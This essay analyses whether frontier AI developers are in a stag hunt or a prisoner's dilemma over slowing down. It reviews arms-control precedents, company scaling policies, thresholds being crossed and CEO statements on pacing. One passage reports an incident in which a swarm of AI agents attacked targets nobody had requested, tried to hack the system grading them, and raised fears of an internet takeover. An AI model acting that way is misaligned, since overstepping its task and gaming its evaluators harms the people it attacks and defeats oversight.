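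Early detection seems to have mattered less than the models in earlier sections imply. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 even though everyone could see it. The INF Treaty survived for more than a decade after Russia probably began to break it. In Gan's model, a side that discovers a breakout returns to racing at once. Kennedy responded almost that quickly in 1961, but the INF violation led to years of meetings and denials. A government that wants detection to deter cheating therefore has to decide beforehand how it will respond.

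### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cheating on any of these agreements would not have been decisive. Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, according to Leitenberg, and the 9M729 hardly changed the military balance, so the United States could survive 18 years of undetected cheating. If a lead in AI can become decisive within a year, as Gan assumes, a detection delay even a tenth as long would be ruinous. In that case, the successes are weak evidence that restraint would hold in AI, and the failures of detection are a serious warning. If a lead in AI gives only a moderate advantage, the INF Treaty is a much better guide.

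Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments controlled the nuclear tests and the missiles and could order a halt. The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for restraining private companies. The American company DuPont had lobbied against the strictest controls, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, after American producers had made progress on substitutes for CFCs. It wanted as many countries as possible to join so that competitors could not move production to places without limits. AI developers could have a similar interest in rules that bind their rivals. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes, while a developer that believes superintelligence is worth trillions has no obvious substitute for it and could only go on selling its existing models.

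Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it was gone, but a developer that deleted a model in front of them might have kept another copy. Biological weapons are more like AI in this respect. Zilinskas presumes that Russia still has the Soviet programme's cultures and recipes and could use them to rebuild the weapons. The Soviet Union also hid the programme behind a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, much as a developer could hide a forbidden training run in a commercial data centre. The INF approach of declaring, counting and monitoring would suit chips better than models, because chips, like missiles, are physical objects.

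The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The Montreal Protocol took more than 15 months to come into force after countries adopted it, and negotiations on the test ban lasted almost five years. In Gan's example, the response window shrinks considerably within a year. The test moratorium was much quicker, beginning about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer. A similar exchange of declarations could halt the most visible AI work while negotiators worked on a treaty. But those ten weeks also gave all three countries time for a last round of tests, and AI developers would have the same reason to rush their training runs before a pause began. To prevent this, a pledge would have to cover runs already under way.

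## What became of the companies' if-then commitments?

Frontier developers have published if-then commitments since 2023, providing three years of evidence on how reliable such promises are without a treaty or inspectors. In the earliest commitments, developers promised to stop at a certain level of danger regardless of what their rivals did. By 2026, the leading developers had made parts of their promises conditional on their rivals' actions. A developer in a stag hunt would make this change, but so would one looking for an excuse to keep racing.

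### The first promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea behind such policies that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Taken literally, this was a promise to accept S, the payoff for restraining alone.

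OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below that threshold, and to publish the resulting framework before a summit in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the threshold. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody had the job of enforcing them.

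An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates Anthropic's 2026 revision lists twelve developers with published policies, ten of which were among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories not listed include Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company in the original group. Even one missing policy can matter a great deal if the other companies will hold back only when everyone does.

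### The policies in late 2026

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked area, such as cyberattacks | "Critical Capability Levels" |
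| **Promised response** | Specified protections, and public reports on the remaining risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A documented case that the model is safe, before wide release |
| **Who judges** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
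| **Pause** | Promised only in certain competitive situations, otherwise optional | Release waits at High; development waits at Critical | Wide release waits for approval |

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached the trigger and whether the response is good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the latest version of that framework an improvement, partly because it adds lower "tracked" levels that give earlier warning and raises a security standard. But the analysis finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic could not tell how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide, and thought the Critical threshold for cyberattacks was extremely high.

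Anthropic goes furthest in letting outsiders check its work. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an independent reviewer to see the full risk report and publish an assessment if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and can disagree publicly but can't stop a release.

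### Three clauses about competitors

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

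Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Part of that difference comes from a change in what the levels measure. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds them. But the provision allowing OpenAI to lower its standards after a rival does was a real change.

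Google DeepMind's position is vaguer. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, the company acknowledges that security measures deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. In the February 2025 version of its policy, Google added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It did not say which organizations it meant, or what it would do if they refused.

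Anthropic had a clause like OpenAI's before OpenAI did. A footnote in its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided it acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to regulate. The 2026 revision replaced the footnote with a list of promises that depend on where Anthropic's rivals stand. The list defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the automated-research threshold.

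| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
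| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the case the other three leave out, which may well be the usual one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and a single careless rival is enough to release it from the second promise.

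### A preference or an excuse?

The second promise closely matches a stag hunt preference, since Anthropic promises to restrain itself when it is confident that the others are doing so. But the standard of proof is high. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, treats their conduct as independent, and takes "strong evidence" to mean being 90 per cent sure that all four have contained the risk. It would then have to be about 97 per cent sure of each. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a developer did better to restrain itself once it was 44 per cent confident that all the others would. Between 44 and 90 per cent, such a developer would gain by restraining itself, but a promise like Anthropic's would not require it to.

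OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's policy leaves it free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI's clause is therefore safer on this point, although it contains no promise to do more when rivals behave well.

Under a clause like OpenAI's, safety standards can fall a long way without any developer breaking a promise. Suppose five developers have such a clause and safeguards worth 8 out of 10, and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. Each of the five may drop to just above 3 if it concludes that its own adjustment adds little to the overall risk. Each could be right about that even if the five adjustments together add a lot. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, its board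 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish its analysis of the competition and say what it has done to encourage regulation.

Adopting these clauses, like signing an assurance contract, doesn't show which game a company is in. Each company judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition, and it could avoid collecting the evidence that would oblige it to stop. An outside auditor who reported on every company's safeguards would make that evidence harder to avoid. The reports would also help a sincere developer, which may now be unable to tell whether the condition holds.

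### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone

Anthropic explained the 2026 revision as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive put it more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

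GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but stresses that it did not lower any of its existing protections. GovAI's initial reaction was still "rather negative". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

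Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a player in a stag hunt. Rivals always had good reason to doubt the original promise, and a conditional one is easier to believe because keeping it would be in Anthropic's interest. But the critics are right that something was lost, because Anthropic's first policy came closest to an offer to go first. In the earlier example, such an offer was enough to bring in all five developers. Without it, the leading developers may each wait for the others to go first.

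The critics' other complaint is that a company that revises an unconditional promise when it becomes inconvenient could revise a conditional one too. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because it relied on the old version would therefore get no advance warning.

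### What happened when models reached the thresholds

The commitments have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. A tripwire with a buffer should work this way, triggering protections before there is proof that the model has crossed the line.

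Keeping the safeguards working was harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the weapons risk, though it still rates that risk as low. Competitors could hardly have detected a gap that Anthropic itself missed for eleven months.

Earlier lapses were smaller. Anthropic's page about the policy lists several from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced some exact requirements with general ones. One reason was to avoid rushed tests, but the changes also made the policy harder to break.

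Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how difficult it is to define a trigger in advance. The threshold addresses the fear that AI will speed up AI research until dangers develop faster than anyone can respond. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low.

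Under the present definition, the pace of progress must double, so that one year brings as much as two would have otherwise, and AI must plausibly account for much of the increase. If models would normally become 9 times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times better. In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI's contribution would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to cancel it out. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate.

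A month later, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Two organizations with access to much the same data could not settle the question, so rivals without access would probably find it even harder.

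On 10 November 2026, in a document for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that a company whose model technically crossed a line without seeming harmful would move the line or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic did neither, and declared the crossing before it had clear evidence of one. This is to the company's credit, but the declaration required less of it than it once would have. The planned response is ambitious security research, logs of all important AI development, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and published reports with external review. It includes a pause only if one of the competitive situations applies.

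Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, after dozens had already moved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

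Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it, so it looks more like a limited unilateral pause of the kind Irving proposed than the automatic result of an if-then commitment. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in such a close race, whereas the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that the delay gains only two or three days unless other research stops too. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt the company that makes it and still give the world very little extra time. The harm to Anthropic may be smaller than Amodei implies, though, since its shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement.

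OpenAI reached its own highest level in the same year. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The announcement came a day after OpenAI reached that conclusion, soon enough to be useful to others. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra, so any halt can have lasted only a couple of months. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help. That result supports OpenAI's rating, but it also means that the public's safety depends heavily on those safeguards, which competitors can't easily assess.

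### How outsiders score the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises they had made to the American government from 2023 onward. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit only for conduct the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

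A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but kept its security measures secret. But rivals can be reassured only by what they can see, so the study measured what matters in a stag hunt.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments had envisaged not developing a model at all in the extreme case. The study graded only what companies had written, so the low scores show that the commitments were often too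 vague to break, but not that any company broke them.

Companies have sometimes done better on goals they describe as non-binding. Anthropic promised to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, and no rival had to act first.

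### What the law now requires

Two legal regimes have made parts of these commitments binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any substantial changes. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which hardly lowers T for a company that earns billions. The law may matter more for making disclosures reliable, since a developer that misdescribes its precautions now breaks the law.

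The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This condition comes closer to a compulsory pause than any of the other rules, and it applies to several rivals at once, as an assurance contract would. The developer judges first what is acceptable, but a regulator can challenge that judgment.

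Neither regime simply turns the companies' voluntary policies into law. OpenAI wrote a separate document for the two regimes and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also deals with California's law in a separate framework, so its promise to delay when its competitors are careful may have no legal force. Because California leaves the content of a framework largely to the developer, a company can weaken its rules, publish its reasons and comply with the weaker version. Competitors can rely on such a document as evidence of what the company is doing now, but they still have to guess what it will do when the next model is ready.

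## Do frontier developers want coordinated restraint?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of the four biggest American AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Their statements don't show which game the developers are in, because a developer could praise joint restraint in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Aumann's objection to promises applies here, since even in deadlock a developer gains if its rivals slow down and so has a reason to recommend restraint whatever it plans to do itself.

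### What would tell the games apart

Some kinds of conduct are more revealing than praise.

| What a developer does | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises joint restraint | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Asks for a law that binds everyone, itself included | Yes | Yes | Only if the law is weak or hurts its rivals more |
| Opens itself to inspection before its rivals do | Has a reason to | Has little reason to | Has little reason to |
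| Matches restraint it can see, with no penalty for racing | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps racing while it doubts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer's request for a law requiring restraint is weaker evidence of a stag hunt than it looks, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could want the same law. In a stag hunt, the law gives the developer confidence that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it stops the others from cheating, and the developer accepts the same penalty for itself in exchange. A sincere request therefore shows that the developer prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual racing (P), but not whether it prefers mutual restraint to racing while the others hold back (T).

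A developer's willingness to be inspected gives us more evidence of whether it wants coordinated restraint. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a developer that lets its rivals inspect it gives up the chance to race in secret and gains nothing unless they open up to inspection too. In a stag hunt, a developer that is holding back wants its rivals to see this, because it may persuade them to hold back as well.

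The best evidence that a developer wants coordinated restraint is that it matches a rival's restraint when nobody would punish it for racing. But rivals that watch each other for years face a kind of punishment for racing, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so even matching restraint would not show how a developer would behave if nobody were watching.

### From the employees' letter to the chief executives

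In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief lists a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

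Signers gave up little, because the letter asked only for the means to slow down. Signing is still mild evidence against deadlock, since someone who would never want to slow down has little reason to ask for the means to do it.

The signers mostly don't decide when a company trains or releases a model, but they may affect the payoffs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If enough engineers prefer to work for a company that holds back, a company that races alone will lose some of them, which lowers T.

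Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September and gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

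In the essay, he also explains why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Nobody could have used the time well, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that period, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In the terms of the formal models discussed earlier, he is claiming that R has risen, because extra time now reduces risk by more.

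Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on other developers and on governments.

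*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Altman added details two days later (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

| Leader | What he endorsed | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress in capabilities | Evaluators at once; limits on speed only with other companies and, for some measures, government support; no more slowing than the American lead over China allows |
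| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and evaluators with the same access | No need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption; pacing does not mean stopping |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | The details still "need working through" |

The antitrust condition matters because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Amodei asked for a waiver. Altman's position is more useful as assurance, because he gives up an excuse for delay. He had been moving in this direction before the essay appeared. Three days earlier, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI wanted a slower race. That week Altman told his staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and could coordinate a pause with other developers, though he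 was unsure whether they would all agree (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". He describes it as one in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

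### Pacing is not a pause

None of the four leaders called for a pause that day. Amodei writes in his September essay that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in Part 2, published on 30 November, he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

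The first of these reasons concerns S, since it is about what happens if democracies stop and others don't. A pause that included China would remove this concern. The other two reasons would still count against a universal pause, because they imply that pausing would give up something valuable to avoid a danger that care could avoid anyway. A developer might prefer racing carefully to pausing together for those two reasons alone, which would put it in deadlock over a pause even if it were in a stag hunt over pacing.

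Amodei sounded more favourable on 6 December, when he conditionally supported a verifiable global freeze, as Betz describes. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", and that he thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two. Someone in deadlock would have no reason to try, so his statement suggests that he ranks a verified global pause above the present race. "Undesirable" in Part 2 may therefore refer mainly to pauses that leave China out, or to permanent ones.

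His own figures also help to explain why China matters so much to him. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead would only just cover one extra year.

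His proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days, at least initially, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, on generous assumptions, that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the delay would use up about 30 to 80 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, which thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, accuses Amodei of implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

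OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Part 2, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

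In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal for a limit that moves with the evidence a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because such a limit can still bind a developer if somebody else decides when to move it. OpenAI also refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. An auditor could check this number much more easily than a claim that a model is safe. But the proposal is an incomplete if-then commitment until OpenAI names a threshold and someone to enforce it.

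### What the risk estimates imply

In the threshold model, the race is a stag hunt if p, the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, is above W/(W + D). Two public statements from September bear on whether this condition holds. Altman told Fortune that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was not acceptable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

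Altman's statement is about how much risk he would accept, not how large he thinks the risk is. If he would refuse a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe when the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence, he must think that a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Hubinger estimates the risk but does not say how he would weigh it against the benefit of winning.

Someone who held both views would be in a stag hunt, but might still have good reason to race. In the earlier example with a 12 per cent risk, a developer had to be 95 per cent confident that each of its four rivals would hold back, and a few supportive posts are unlikely to produce that. So the gap between what these people say about the danger and what their companies do is not in itself evidence of hypocrisy.

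Applying Hubinger's figure to Anthropic has a more serious problem. He doesn't run the company, and his estimate covers AI built by anybody, whereas T depends on how dangerous Anthropic's own AI would be if everyone else had stopped. Amodei founded the company on the theory that its participation could lower the overall risk, and Part 2 says that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

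Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe from a typical developer's AI at 12 per cent but the risk from his own company's at 5 per cent. If he thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, his own company's risk is below the threshold, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma, however much he fears everyone else's AI. The belief that one's own AI is safer seems natural to pioneers and imitators alike, and it is especially tempting for a company whose founders set out to be the careful ones.

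In the earlier example based on RAND's model, an agreement to slow down was a stag hunt only if haste added more than about 5.6 percentage points to the risk. An executive who expected a 12 per cent risk from rushing would have to believe that care could cut it to about 6 per cent. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk probably implies a cut that large, but it is much less clear that a slowdown of a few weeks would achieve one.

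### What the companies have given up

Anthropic's September commitment to admit evaluators was a real first move. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and two and a half hours later OpenAI promised to do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Players in a stag hunt should respond to each other this way, but a developer gives up much less by accepting inspection than by restraining its development.

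Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. The researchers published an estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The company that had led the call for pacing had therefore been speeding up. Because the comparison covers a whole year, it can't show whether Anthropic changed course after September.

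OpenAI says it now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Its older policy focused on finished models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the new emphasis on safety would have a downside. He also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a listing gives up, or at least delays, a large amount of new money, but it doesn't slow research directly, and a company may have commercial reasons for waiting.

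Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial offering on record. Eleven days later, it announced a six-week training delay, which is the clearest case of a developer slowing down before its rivals.

But if the delay cost Anthropic little, it is weak evidence of the company's preferences, because a company that was bluffing would have been willing to delay too. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, which a bluffing company would have welcomed, though other parts of the announcement or unrelated events may have caused the rise.

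In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after the industry's leaders called for a general slowdown, Martin notes. He thinks market pressure strongly discourages restraint even if the executives are sincere, especially when AI investment could account for as much as 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Companies that have committed such sums to chips and data centres lose more from a joint slowdown, which lowers R.

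Anthropic's other unilateral step was a 14-day version of the proposed waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from everybody. A developer in a stag hunt would take a small step alone and offer a larger one if the others did the same, but so would a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that trusted the law to stop its rivals from cheating.

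The companies have also acted together once, on 29 September, when six of them signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could later help to verify restraint, but the agreement included no commitment to slow down, although the same industry had called for a slower pace 17 days earlier.

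### The charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were making "another bid for regulatory capture" or trying to influence the election. Regulatory capture means companies shaping the rules that govern them for their own benefit, for example by making it harder for smaller competitors to catch up.

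Sacks's dare is an unfair test of whether a developer wants coordinated restraint, because a developer in a stag hunt wants it but would still refuse to slow down alone. The test would be fair if each company could see that the other had accepted. Since then, OpenAI has said that it won't wait for legislation, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. Both responses count against the charge, though only Anthropic's involves a measurable delay.

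In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious of Anthropic's call for a slower AI race because Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The company was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was describing a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf welcomes the idea that regulation can change companies' incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

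A complete halt would hurt the leading developer most, as an earlier example showed, but uniform pacing could suit a leader very well, because everyone would slow down and keep their place. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Leaders may be more willing to agree to pacing for that reason, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they sincerely want restraint.

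The details of Amodei's proposals fit the capture theory less well. He would let the government block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and the leading companies would reach those thresholds first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei also opposes any broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to protect itself would want both the ban and the weaker liability. Other details fit the theory better. Mandatory evaluators and risk assessments cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and an antitrust waiver would let the leading companies discuss their plans in private.

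Capture also doesn't easily explain why Musk and Altman agreed. If the rules mainly favoured Anthropic, its closest rivals should have objected. A scheme that favoured all the leading companies over everyone else is more plausible. Berkowitz suggests that the companies also share a wish to avoid a harsher law, such as the forced pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In that case, they fear what politicians will do if the race continues, which lowers P and makes joint pacing more attractive. Pacing might lose its appeal once the political pressure eased, though.

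Developers can be in a stag hunt even if their motives are selfish. A company that expects a joint slowdown to save it money or preserve its position has a higher payoff from mutual restraint (R), so it is more likely to keep its side of the bargain. The public should still care about the motive, because such a company will want a slowdown that protects its market, whether or not that slowdown makes AI safer.

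### Company by company

Anthropic has given the best evidence that it wants coordinated pacing. It has opened itself to inspectors, delayed a training run and asked for laws that would bind it. That makes deadlock over pacing unlikely. It is unclear whether Anthropic would hold back if it could safely race alone, because it regards itself as unusually careful and wants democracies to stay ahead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too, and he notes Amodei's admission that a company can raise the industry's standards from second place, though less powerfully. Anthropic also has more critics than before. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, just after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared the company unsafe.

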